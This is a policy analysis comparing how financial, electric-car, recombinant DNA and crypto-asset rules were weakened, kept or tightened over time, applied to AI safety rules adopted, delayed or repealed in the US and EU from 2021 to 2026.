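Financial rules are a better comparison for the details of AI safety rules, because both are technical, rely on expert regulators, and impose large costs on a few rich companies. Two American law professors have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the history of financial rules.

*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, by John Coffee of Columbia University, describes a "regulatory sine curve". In his account, a crisis lets politicians organize the public and pass a reform, but regulators then implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually cut it back. Coffee bases this on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-organized groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. If a rule saves 100 million people $2 each and costs five banks $20 million each, the public gains twice as much as the banks lose, but every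 bank will hire lobbyists and nobody will spend a day defending $2.

Roberta Romano of Yale University argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014) that financial rules are too hard to remove. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, she writes, before anyone knows what went wrong, so it adopts proposals that happen to be ready, many of which fit the problem badly. Markets then change in ways nobody foresaw, but the American system makes laws difficult to revise or repeal. Each crisis adds another layer of rules, a pattern she calls a one-way ratchet.

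Both accept Banner's finding that crashes tend to produce regulation, but they disagree about what happens next. Their main test cases are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The table tracks some of the best-known provisions of the two acts. Coffee concentrates on provisions that were later weakened, so the table also includes several that were not.

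| Provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| **Sarbanes-Oxley (2002)** | |
| Chief executives must certify their company's accounts | Still in force |
| A new board oversees auditors | Still exists; the House voted in 2025 to abolish it, but the Senate dropped the proposal |
| Outside auditors must check a company's internal controls | Weakened; Congress and regulators exempted many smaller and newer companies in 2010, 2012 and 2020 |
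| **Dodd-Frank (2010)** | |
| Regulators must curb bonuses that reward dangerous risks | Never took effect; regulators did not adopt a final rule |
| Shareholders may put their own board candidates on the company's ballot | Never took effect; a court struck down the rule in 2011 |
| Banks must move some derivatives trading into separate companies | Congress repealed most of it in 2014 |
| Large banks face stricter supervision | Weakened; Congress raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets in 2018 |
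| Banks may not trade for their own profit (the Volcker Rule) | Took effect in 2015; Congress exempted small banks in 2018, and regulators loosened it in 2019 and 2020 |
| A new bureau protects borrowers and other consumers | Still exists; Congress cut the cap on its funding by nearly half in 2025 |
| Many derivatives must go through clearing houses | Still in force |
| The government pays people who report financial crimes | Still in force |

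Both acts remain law, but of the eleven provisions, four are largely intact, four are weaker, and three never took effect or lost most of their content. The sample is too small and selective for the exact proportions to mean much, but it does show that a statute can remain law even when some of its provisions have been weakened or never took effect.

### Provision by provision

Sarbanes-Oxley's rule on internal controls shows how a regulator can make a law stricter before anyone weakens it. Controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. The statute required outside auditors to "attest to" management's assessment of them. In 2004 the new auditing board turned this into a full audit, which was very expensive for small companies. Coffee (2018) accepts in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that this was overregulation and that officials corrected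 it quickly. This case fits poorly with Romano's theory, because she expects such mistakes to be hard to fix. The rest of Sarbanes-Oxley fits it better, since the certification of accounts and the auditing board have lasted 24 years.

Dodd-Frank left far more to regulators, and many of its rules were late. Romano reports that after four years the agencies had missed 45 percent of 280 deadlines. They had finished only 52 percent of the 398 rules the act required and hadn't proposed 24 percent. About 190 rules were still unfinished before Congress had made any major cuts to the statute.

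Romano and Coffee explain such delays differently. Romano acknowledges that lobbying slowed the agencies, but argues that regulators want to satisfy Congress, so a rule they can't finish in several years was probably a bad idea. Coffee thinks the industry outlasted its opponents. *Testimony of Dennis M. Kelleher* (2025) supports Coffee by citing a study of the Volcker Rule, which found that 93.6 percent of the agencies' meetings on it were with industry representatives. Kelleher runs Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The number of meetings shows how one-sided the pressure was, but not how much the meetings changed the rule.

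The rule on bonuses is Coffee's best example. Before 2008, bankers could earn millions by closing deals that later ruined their banks. Draft rules would have required the biggest banks to hold back up to 60 percent of senior executives' bonuses for four years, so the banks could cancel the payments if the deals went bad. Regulators published drafts in 2011 and 2016, and several of the agencies tried again in 2024, but no final rule resulted. Because the rule was never adopted, its failure would not appear in a count of repeals. Coffee considers this failure the reform's most important defeat. It began under the president who had signed the act, so a change of government can't fully explain it.

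The change to the supervision of large banks was more debatable. Nearly everyone, including Coffee, thought the original threshold of $50 billion was too low. He was less sure about $250 billion, which freed around two dozen banks from the strictest treatment. He pointed out that Countrywide, the mortgage lender at the center of the 2008 crisis, had been between the two figures. Silicon Valley Bank, also in that range, became one of the largest bank failures in American history in 2023. Kelleher blames the loosening of the rules for that year's failures. It probably contributed, but the stricter rules might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. A sharp rise in interest rates had destroyed much of the value of its bonds, and the government's stress tests at the time did not include such a rise.

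Coffee thinks that voters rarely defend numerical thresholds in regulations. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, no politician could have proposed repealing the rules on mutual funds. But the exact size at which a bank becomes dangerous means little to most people, so lobbyists could push to change it with little public opposition. A legal threshold for which AI models need safety testing would probably be just as obscure.

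The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supports both theories. In 2018, Coffee described it as "effectively placed in a deep freeze" by a hostile director. After the 2020 election, a new director made it one of Washington's most active regulators. In 2025, new leaders who were also hostile to the bureau told its staff to stop work and tried to dismiss most of them. If Congress had abolished the bureau in 2018, its supporters would have needed a new law to bring it back, but because the statute survived, they needed only a new director. Opponents therefore have a good reason to want repeal as well as lax enforcement, because repeal is harder to reverse.

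The rules have continued to erode under the second Trump administration. In November 2025, banking regulators approved a cut to the capital that the largest banks must hold relative to their total assets, effective the following April. But a law that eventually weakens can still do a lot of good in the meantime. Kelleher, a severe critic of the rollbacks, says that the biggest banks' capital increased substantially after Dodd-Frank and that the reforms helped them through the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020.

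Coffee and Romano can both be right, because Romano looks at how many rules accumulate and Coffee looks at how strictly those rules bind the companies they cover. Few major financial statutes disappear, as Romano's view suggests, but a country can add rules after every crisis while many of the older ones grow weaker.

Their remedies conflict more directly. Romano would put sunset clauses in crisis laws, so that Congress had to vote again once it knew more. She expects companies to lobby less fiercely against a rule if they know Congress will reconsider it. Coffee proposes a permanent watchdog, whose members would choose their own successors and could delay a regulator's attempt to weaken a rule. If his account of lobbying is correct, sunset clauses are dangerous, because the vote on renewal would come after the public had lost interest. It is hard to pass anything through Congress, which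 normally protects an existing law but helps the law's opponents if it has a sunset clause. Extra subsidies under the Affordable Care Act expired at the end of 2025 because Congress failed to renew them.

### Europe's slower cycle

Coffee found that the European Union had been slower than the United States to adopt reforms after 2008, but by 2018 it had not begun to retreat from them. Officials were planning to strengthen enforcement, partly because of scandals in which criminals had laundered money through European banks.

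He suggested that the EU's divided politics slowed both halves of the cycle. In the United States, one party can win the presidency and Congress and then reverse its rivals' work. No single party competes across the whole EU, and a lobbyist who persuades the French or German government still has to persuade many others. If he is right, European AI rules should be slow to disappear for the same reasons they are slow to pass.

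Coffee added that Europe's retreat might only be delayed, and some later events support this. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed stricter capital rules for banks' trading by another year, to 2027. It also proposed easing the rules on securitization, in which banks package loans and sell them to investors. But the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority started work that summer. Europe has begun to loosen some of its post-crisis rules, about a decade after American lawmakers started to do the same.

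### Do laws passed at a peak fade sooner?

The popular argument about AI depends on laws passed at the height of public attention eroding faster than similar laws passed in quieter times, not just on laws eroding in general. No study isolates this difference. Doing so would be difficult because crisis laws also tend to be more ambitious, more rushed and more expensive for the companies they regulate. Any of these could shorten a law's life, even if attention had no effect. A good test would compare laws of similar strictness on the same subject, passed at different levels of attention, and track their enforcement as well as their text.

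The existing studies each miss part of this. Ragusa's model predicts repeal from public concern later on, not from concern when the law passed. Freitas-Groff's main comparison can't be used to answer the question either, because his narrow winners and narrow losers had both just been through a campaign.

His finding that policies with more news coverage persisted less comes closest. But he measured coverage from before the election campaign, which reflects the usual level of interest in a subject, not how much attention rose for the vote. If he is right about why policies persist, usual interest and a brief surge of attention should have opposite effects. Laws on a subject that is always in the news should be less secure because people keep fighting over it, while laws passed during a brief surge of attention to a normally obscure subject should last because nearly everyone soon forgets about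 them. AI safety might have looked like a normally obscure subject in 2021, but it is much harder to see it that way now.

Coffee's own comparison suggests that a peak in attention does not determine how long a law will last. The securities laws that followed the crash of 1929 stayed largely untouched for about half a century. Dodd-Frank also followed a crash and intense public anger, but it began to erode within a few years. Coffee thinks the earlier laws may have lasted longer because the villains of 1929 were more vivid and the remedies matched what people thought they had done. After 2008 the public was angry about bailouts, while the law dealt mostly with systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. Few voters understood that risk well enough to notice when Congress and regulators began to relax the rules against it.

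## Three technology rules after expectations changed

Financial laws regulate an industry that nobody expects to vanish, but officials who write rules for a new technology have to guess what it will become, and they often guess wrong. In 1990, California ordered carmakers to sell electric cars, which almost nobody could buy at the time. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted genetic engineering because scientists feared it might create new diseases. In 2020, the European Union proposed rules for crypto-assets, such as Bitcoin, and the market soared and crashed before the rules became law. Expectations changed a great deal in all three cases, but the rules had very different outcomes.

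### California's electric car mandate

In January 1990, General Motors showed a prototype battery-powered sports car, and in April it promised to put the car into production. That September, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, adopted its zero-emission vehicle mandate. According to CARB's *Updated Informative Digest*, the seven largest carmakers had to make 2 percent of the cars and lightest trucks they produced for California emission-free from model year 1998, and 5 percent from 2001. In 2003 the requirement would rise to 10 percent and extend to all but the smallest carmakers. Carmakers could choose the technology and trade credits, but the board expected them to build battery cars.

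Batteries improved more slowly than the board had hoped, and it loosened the mandate four times in seven years.

| Year | What CARB changed |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept 10 percent for 2003; in return, carmakers agreed to supply more than 1,800 advanced battery cars |
| 1998 | Let large carmakers use very clean gasoline cars for up to six of the ten percentage points |
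| 2001 | Let hybrids and similar cars cover half of the other four points, and gave extra credit for early and long-range electric cars |
| 2003 | Delayed the start to 2005 and offered an alternative based on hydrogen fuel cells |

The official requirement for 2003 stayed at 10 percent until the last of these changes, but it came to mean much less. Take a large carmaker that produced 100,000 covered vehicles for California in 2003. Under the 1990 rule, 10,000 of them had to be emission-free. The 1998 changes reduced this to 4,000, and the 2001 changes to 2,000. The company could then use the extra credits. A fuel cell car counted as 10 vehicles, and a bonus for early introduction multiplied that by 1.25, so the company needed only

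2,000 ÷ (10 × 1.25) = 160 cars.

WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) called that year's cut an apparent admission that batteries still cost too much and performed too poorly. But the same changes raised the requirement for later years, to 16 percent by 2018, so the board was mostly postponing its ambitions.

General Motors and DaimlerChrysler sued over the concession to hybrids in 2002, arguing that credits for efficient hybrids amounted to a fuel economy standard, which only the federal government may set. In June, a federal judge barred CARB from enforcing the 2001 changes for the 2003 and 2004 model years. CARB responded in 2003 by removing every reference to fuel economy. It also acknowledged that the cost of battery cars had not fallen significantly since 2001, and it now expected more from fuel cells. If all the large carmakers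 chose the alternative path, they would build 250 fuel cell cars in 2005–2008, rising to 50,000 in 2015–2017. This forecast was also wrong, because batteries improved and fuel cell cars remained rare.

A state leaflet, *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), maintained that the mandate's underlying goal had never changed. A distant goal puts little pressure on a carmaker, but keeping the mandate in place mattered later because CARB could tighten an existing rule when batteries improved. It had a regular opportunity to do so in the reviews that Collantes describes in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, which took place every two years and had led to several of the earlier revisions.

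The change of direction was gradual. In 2008 the board cut the number of fully emission-free cars it required for 2012–2014 but added tens of thousands of plug-in hybrids. It adopted stricter requirements in 2012, the year the first Tesla Model S came off the assembly line. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2024. According to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026), Californians had bought 1.5 million zero-emission vehicles by 2023, two years ahead of the state's target. The mandate probably helped, since Tesla earned money by selling credits to carmakers that fell short. But battery prices fell mostly because of worldwide production for phones, laptops and eventually cars, which California did not control.

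In 2022, CARB approved its most ambitious version, Advanced Clean Cars II. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) gives its targets as 35 percent of new car sales in 2026, rising to 100 percent in 2035.

### Congress and the waivers

California's rule had a legal weakness unrelated to batteries. Under the Clean Air Act, the state can enforce its own vehicle standards only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. Other states may then copy the standards. The EPA published its waiver for the 2022 rule on January 6, 2025, two weeks before President Trump took office. In February, the new administration sent that waiver and two others, for trucks, to Congress as if they were agency rules. This let the Senate reject them by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act. Congress disapproved all three waivers, and Trump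 signed the resolutions on June 12.

California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver is a decision on one state's application, not a rule, and that Congress had never before used the act this way, according to Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. Both the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the act did not cover these waivers. At a hearing on whether to dismiss the case, the judge suggested that California's argument was legally untested but that there was "some irregularity" in what Congress had done, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. The court had not ruled on the merits by late October 2026.

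A second case has gone better for California so far. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009. EPA (2026) argued that earlier administrations had broken the law by failing to submit them. On September 2, another federal judge blocked the move and accused the agency of "gamesmanship" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The injunction is preliminary and does not restore the 2022 rule.

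For now, carmakers have no enforceable duty to sell electric cars in California. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Emergency Regulations* (2025) points out that the older sales requirement expired with model year 2025, because the 2022 rule was due to take over from 2026. When Congress removed the 2022 rule's waiver, no earlier sales requirement was left to replace it. In March 2026, CARB made permanent a set of emergency regulations that keep its older limits on exhaust pollution and make compliance with the 2022 rule voluntary. The alliance complained that its members could still face penalties if California wins its lawsuit.

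Disappointing technology explains the changes of 1996 to 2003 well, but only a small part of what happened in 2025. Electric cars worked by then, and millions of people drove them. Control of the federal government had changed hands, and Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief. They had reason to worry about the 2026 target of 35 percent. Zero-emission vehicles made up about 25 percent of new car sales in California in 2023, but only 19.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the California Energy Commission's *California ZEV Sales Maintain Strong Performance in Q3* (2026). Congress had ended the federal tax credit for electric cars a year earlier, so it is impossible to tell how close carmakers would have come to the target if both the rule and the credit had survived.

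### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had planned to give it DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, but he held off when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments.

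About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how to end the pause. They had almost no data on the danger, so they agreed to match the precautions for each kind of experiment to their best guess at its risk. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The scientists thought the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

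The Asilomar recommendations had no legal force, but an NIH committee used them as the starting point for official guidelines. NIH released the guidelines on June 23, 1976, and applied them the same day to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Scientists who broke them risked losing their funding. Congress considered extending the guidelines to private companies but never passed a law to do so. Some states and cities made their own rules, and many companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily.

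NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines had no clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to relax a precaution could look like an attempt to break the rules, even when the evidence supported it. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, describes the resulting "long struggle" in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. The struggle ended in December 1978.

The 1978 version fixed the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the advisory committee discussed each proposal and any public comments in an open session, and the director of NIH made the final decision. The committee also gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. NIH then revised the rules about every three months. In January 1980, it relaxed the physical precautions for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies.

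None of the feared accidents had happened by then, but that was weak evidence of safety because the precautions might have prevented them. Direct tests were more informative. In an experiment published in 1979, NIH scientists put DNA from a tumor-causing mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. They worked in a maximum-containment laboratory in case the fears were justified. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

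Commercial interests also favored looser rules. Shares in the biotechnology company Genentech more than doubled in price within an hour of their first public sale in October 1980. But the rules had begun to loosen before this boom, and some of the scientists who had called for the pause, including James Watson, had already decided that they had exaggerated the danger. The committee also refused in 1982 to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, which would be hard to explain if it had simply given in to industry.

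The guidelines are still in force after 50 years. NIH adjusted details in 2001, such as who could report on a study to the agency, and has since extended the guidelines to synthetic DNA. University of Mary Washington's *Projects Involving Recombinant DNA* still refers researchers to them. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant or synthetic DNA research must apply the guidelines to all such work, including privately funded projects, and set up a local committee to review it. Many routine experiments are now exempt.

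*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) cites the first guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. The scientists did warn of the risks and propose the precautions, but NIH could enforce them because it paid for the research. It had much less influence over companies that didn't need its money.

### The European Union's crypto-asset law

In June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a stablecoin, which is a crypto-asset whose issuer tries to hold its value steady, usually by tying it to ordinary money. Facebook had more than two billion users, and officials feared that a private currency on that scale could destabilize the financial system. According to IFLR's *PRIMER*, these concerns led to the first draft of the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA).

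The table combines the main legislative steps, most of them from Digital Policy Alert, with the approximate price of Bitcoin at the time.

| Date | Step | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | The European Commission proposes MiCA | $11,000 |
| November 2021 | The Council, which represents national governments, agrees its position | $58,000 |
| June 2022 | The Council and the European Parliament reach a deal | $20,000 |
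| April 2023 | Parliament approves the final text | $28,000 |
| June 2024 | The stablecoin rules take effect | $63,000 |
| December 2024 | The other rules take effect | $93,000 |

Two collapses in 2022 could have affected the law. In May, the stablecoin TerraUSD lost nearly all its value, and investors in it and a linked currency lost about $40 billion. FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt in November after using its customers' money to cover losses elsewhere.

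FTX collapsed too late to change MiCA's content. The Council had backed the agreed text on October 5, 2022 (Piazzi, 2022, *EU’s Proposed Legislation Regulating Cryptoassets, MiCA, Heralds New Era of Regulatory Scrutiny*), and Parliament voted the following April on a draft that negotiators had agreed the year before (Mondaq, 2023). The bankruptcy increased the pressure to finish. CoinDesk (2022) obtained a letter in which the EU commissioner Mairead McGuinness urged a faster vote after repeated procedural delays. Parliament still took almost five more months to pass the law, by 517 votes to 38 (*Europe Is Taking a Lead to Bring Crypto in From the Cold*, 2023).

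TerraUSD is a better candidate, because it failed about seven weeks before the June deal. According to Fordham Law, its collapse accelerated efforts to address the risks of stablecoins. But the Commission had already proposed stablecoin rules in 2020 because of Libra, so the collapse probably strengthened the case for provisions that were mostly in the proposal already. The crypto crash therefore only partly fits Banner's finding that falling markets lead to new regulation. It helped to pass a bill that officials had written before the boom peaked.

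Dechert's *Countdown to MiCA* (2022) says the deal covered issuers of stablecoins and unbacked crypto-assets, trading venues, and the wallets where people keep their holdings. DLA Piper's *MiCA & TFR* (2023) describes a companion law that requires firms to identify the sender and recipient of each transfer. Under MiCA, a stablecoin issuer must hold reserves and repay customers at face value when they ask. Crypto firms need a license from only one national regulator to operate across the EU.

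That license gave part of the industry a reason to support the law. IFLR quotes the view that MiCA could make Europe a leader in crypto. Ulrich Bindseil and Jürgen Schaaf, two officials at the European Central Bank, disliked the law for much the same reason, arguing in a November 2022 essay that people would take regulation as a sign of official acceptance (discussed in Gottschalk, *European Union Regulates Market in Crypto-Assets (MiCA)*). Firms that have paid for a license now also benefit when regulators shut out rivals without one.

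Under MiCA, large exchanges stopped offering European customers Tether, the most widely used stablecoin, because its issuer had not sought authorization. Member states could let existing firms operate without a MiCA license until July 1, 2026. A week before that deadline, Euronews' *Neue EU-Kryptoregeln* (2026) reported that hundreds of firms were about to leave the market. In August, *Thousands of crypto firms miss EU license deadline* (Hodge, 2026) reported that thousands had missed the deadline. These counts don't show how much of the market the firms served, but the authorities did not extend the deadline to keep them.

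Lax licensing could weaken MiCA, since a firm can apply in whichever country seems easiest. In 2025 the EU's securities regulator criticized Malta for approving a firm before resolving important questions about it. That December, the Commission proposed moving the supervision of crypto firms to the EU level. Crypto prices had passed their earlier peak by the time the whole law took effect, but so far officials have mostly discussed how to apply it more strictly.

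### What each rule depended on

The state of the market at adoption seems to explain two of the three cases. California adopted its mandate amid high expectations and loosened it when they faded. The EU adopted MiCA after a crash, and it is still intact. The DNA guidelines don't fit, because NIH adopted them amid fear and relaxed them while excitement about biotechnology was growing. Expectations in 1990 also can't explain why California tightened its mandate in 2012 and 2022.

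What each rule depended on gives a better account of the timing.

| Rule | What it depended on | What officials learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's mandate | Electric cars becoming good and cheap enough to sell | Batteries disappointed, then improved | Loosened it from 1996, tightened it from 2012 |
| DNA guidelines | Experiments being dangerous | Most were much safer than scientists had feared | Loosened them from 1978 |
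| MiCA | Somebody selling crypto-assets or services in the EU | Prices crashed, then recovered | Kept it |

A mandate becomes expensive if the technology disappoints. Suppose a carmaker has to sell 10,000 electric cars a year, and each costs $10,000 more to build than buyers will pay. The carmaker loses $100 million a year and has a strong reason to fight the rule. If better batteries shrink the gap to $1,000, the loss falls to $10 million. Under MiCA, by contrast, a firm that loses its customers can close and stop paying to comply. A slump in crypto therefore reduces both the total cost of the law and the number of firms with a reason to lobby against it.

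MiCA also shows that a rule can remain useful after the fear that prompted it has passed. Facebook's partners abandoned Libra in early 2022, before the EU had reached a deal on MiCA. A rule limited to currencies issued by giant social networks would have had nothing to regulate, but MiCA covered any stablecoin on sale, so it was still useful when a very different one failed that May.

This explanation does not account for the 2025 votes in Congress, when California lost a mandate for a technology that worked. The state needed federal permission to enforce the mandate, and politicians who opposed it found a way to withdraw that permission by a simple majority. A rule can fail even when its assumptions are right if enforcing it requires the consent of people who oppose it.

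How easily officials could change each rule may matter as much as what it depended on. CARB's board could revise the mandate itself, and NIH's director had final say over the guidelines, while changing MiCA requires the Commission, Parliament and a large majority of national governments to agree. Coffee saw the same slowness in Europe's financial reforms. The EU also adopted MiCA only three and a half years ago, and California's mandate had not changed by that age either. CARB first loosened it more than five years after adoption, before any carmaker had to comply.

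Three chosen cases can't separate these explanations. There is only one rule of each kind, and the rules also differ in decade, country, industry and type of regulator, any of which could account for the results. Knowing a rule's fate also makes it easier to say what the rule depended on. Before 2022, an observer might have called MiCA a response to a feared harm, because of Libra, and predicted that it would fade when Facebook gave up. All three rules are well known partly because they lasted long enough to have a history, so they can't be used to estimate how often rules survive or to draw conclusions about proposals that legislatures never adopted.

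A fairer comparison would look at similar rules adopted in different market conditions, and crypto may be providing one. The EU adopted MiCA, which requires stablecoin issuers to hold reserves, during a slump. The United States adopted the GENIUS Act, which has the same basic requirement, during a boom in July 2025, with Bitcoin near $120,000. The next crypto crash will test whether market conditions at the time of adoption affect how long such rules last.

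## AI rules adopted, delayed and repealed since 2021

AI has not yet had a crash like crypto's in 2022, but governments have already revoked, replaced or postponed several of the AI safety rules they adopted during the boom. The table lists the main rules, an important bill that failed and a set of voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Adopted | Main duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
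| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Developers of the most powerful models report safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Companies take care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring | The state postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Companies control the risks of AI in sensitive uses and of general-purpose models | Partly in effect, with some duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
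| California's SB 1047 | Never | Developers guard against catastrophic harm and hire auditors | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Six companies set up safety teams and hire auditors | Voluntary, with its first deadlines on December 31 |

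Attention to AI was high and rising throughout this period, according to the Pew polls. The record can show whether governments wait for expectations to fall before they delay or repeal rules, but not whether rules adopted at a peak fare worse than others, because no comparable rule dates from a period of low attention.

### The EU's new timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of these uses, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the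 world that place AI on the EU market.

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages. In 2026 the EU changed several of the dates through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
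| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The EU's AI omnibus gave companies using AI in hiring or lending another 16 months to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules, and makers of products containing AI another 12. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of those rules would have started to apply.

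The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the delay to some countries' lateness in choosing authorities to enforce the rules and to the lack of harmonised standards. These standards turn a general legal requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into specific procedures. A company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

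The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. It also proposed final dates of December 2027 and August 2028 in case that never happened. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament rejected the conditional start in favor of fixed dates. They chose the Commission's final dates, which gave companies certainty and the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

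Postponement also exempts more systems. As Cuatrecasas explains, if a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 can qualify, but under the original timetable it would have had to comply from its first day on the market. The effect should be modest for software that companies update often, but could be larger for products with stable designs.

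The omnibus weakened some other duties. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Machinery moved to a separate set of rules that the Commission has yet to write, and more medium-sized firms got simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. But the omnibus also added the ban on sexual deepfakes and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to investigate companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because the AI Act still regulates too much. White & Case similarly conclude that the delay barely reduces the work companies will eventually have to do.

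The omnibus barely loosened the rules for the most capable models. The duties to assess their most serious risks and report major incidents are in the chapter on general-purpose models, whose dates did not change. The Commission has not requested harmonised standards for that chapter and relies on a code of practice instead, so the lack of standards did not force a delay.

### Executive Order 14110

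President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, soon after Americans' concern about AI rose sharply. The order used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. It also gave federal agencies dozens of tasks.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, a few hours after taking office. It had lasted 448 days. Republicans had promised this in their July 2024 platform, which called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation. The day after the revocation, Trump and OpenAI's chief executive announced Stargate, a plan for companies to invest up to $500 billion in AI data centers. Two days later, Trump signed a new order that made American "global AI dominance" official policy.

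The new administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up under Biden to test models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center continued to test models, but developers were no longer under an order to report to the government.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

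Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed the bill. Newsom's argument about small models would support a broader law, but SB 53, which he signed in 2025, also concentrated on the largest developers.

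That law was SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. In between, he asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require annual audits, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. This fits Freitas-Groff's observation that failed proposals in Congress often pass later in a weaker form.

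New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it took effect. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Lawmakers agreed to drop a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. AI Law Tracker gives the act's effective date as January 1, 2027.

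States have continued to pass new rules. Illinois adopted an AI safety law in 2026 that requires an annual independent audit, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). The same requirement had failed in California less than two years earlier, in 2024.

### Colorado's replacement

Colorado's AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent illegal discrimination by AI that influenced decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, he publicly expressed concern about its effect on the AI industry and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

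In a special session in August 2025, Colorado legislators tried to rewrite the state's AI Act, could not agree on how, and postponed it to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement applies from January 1, 2027, eleven months after the original law was due to start.

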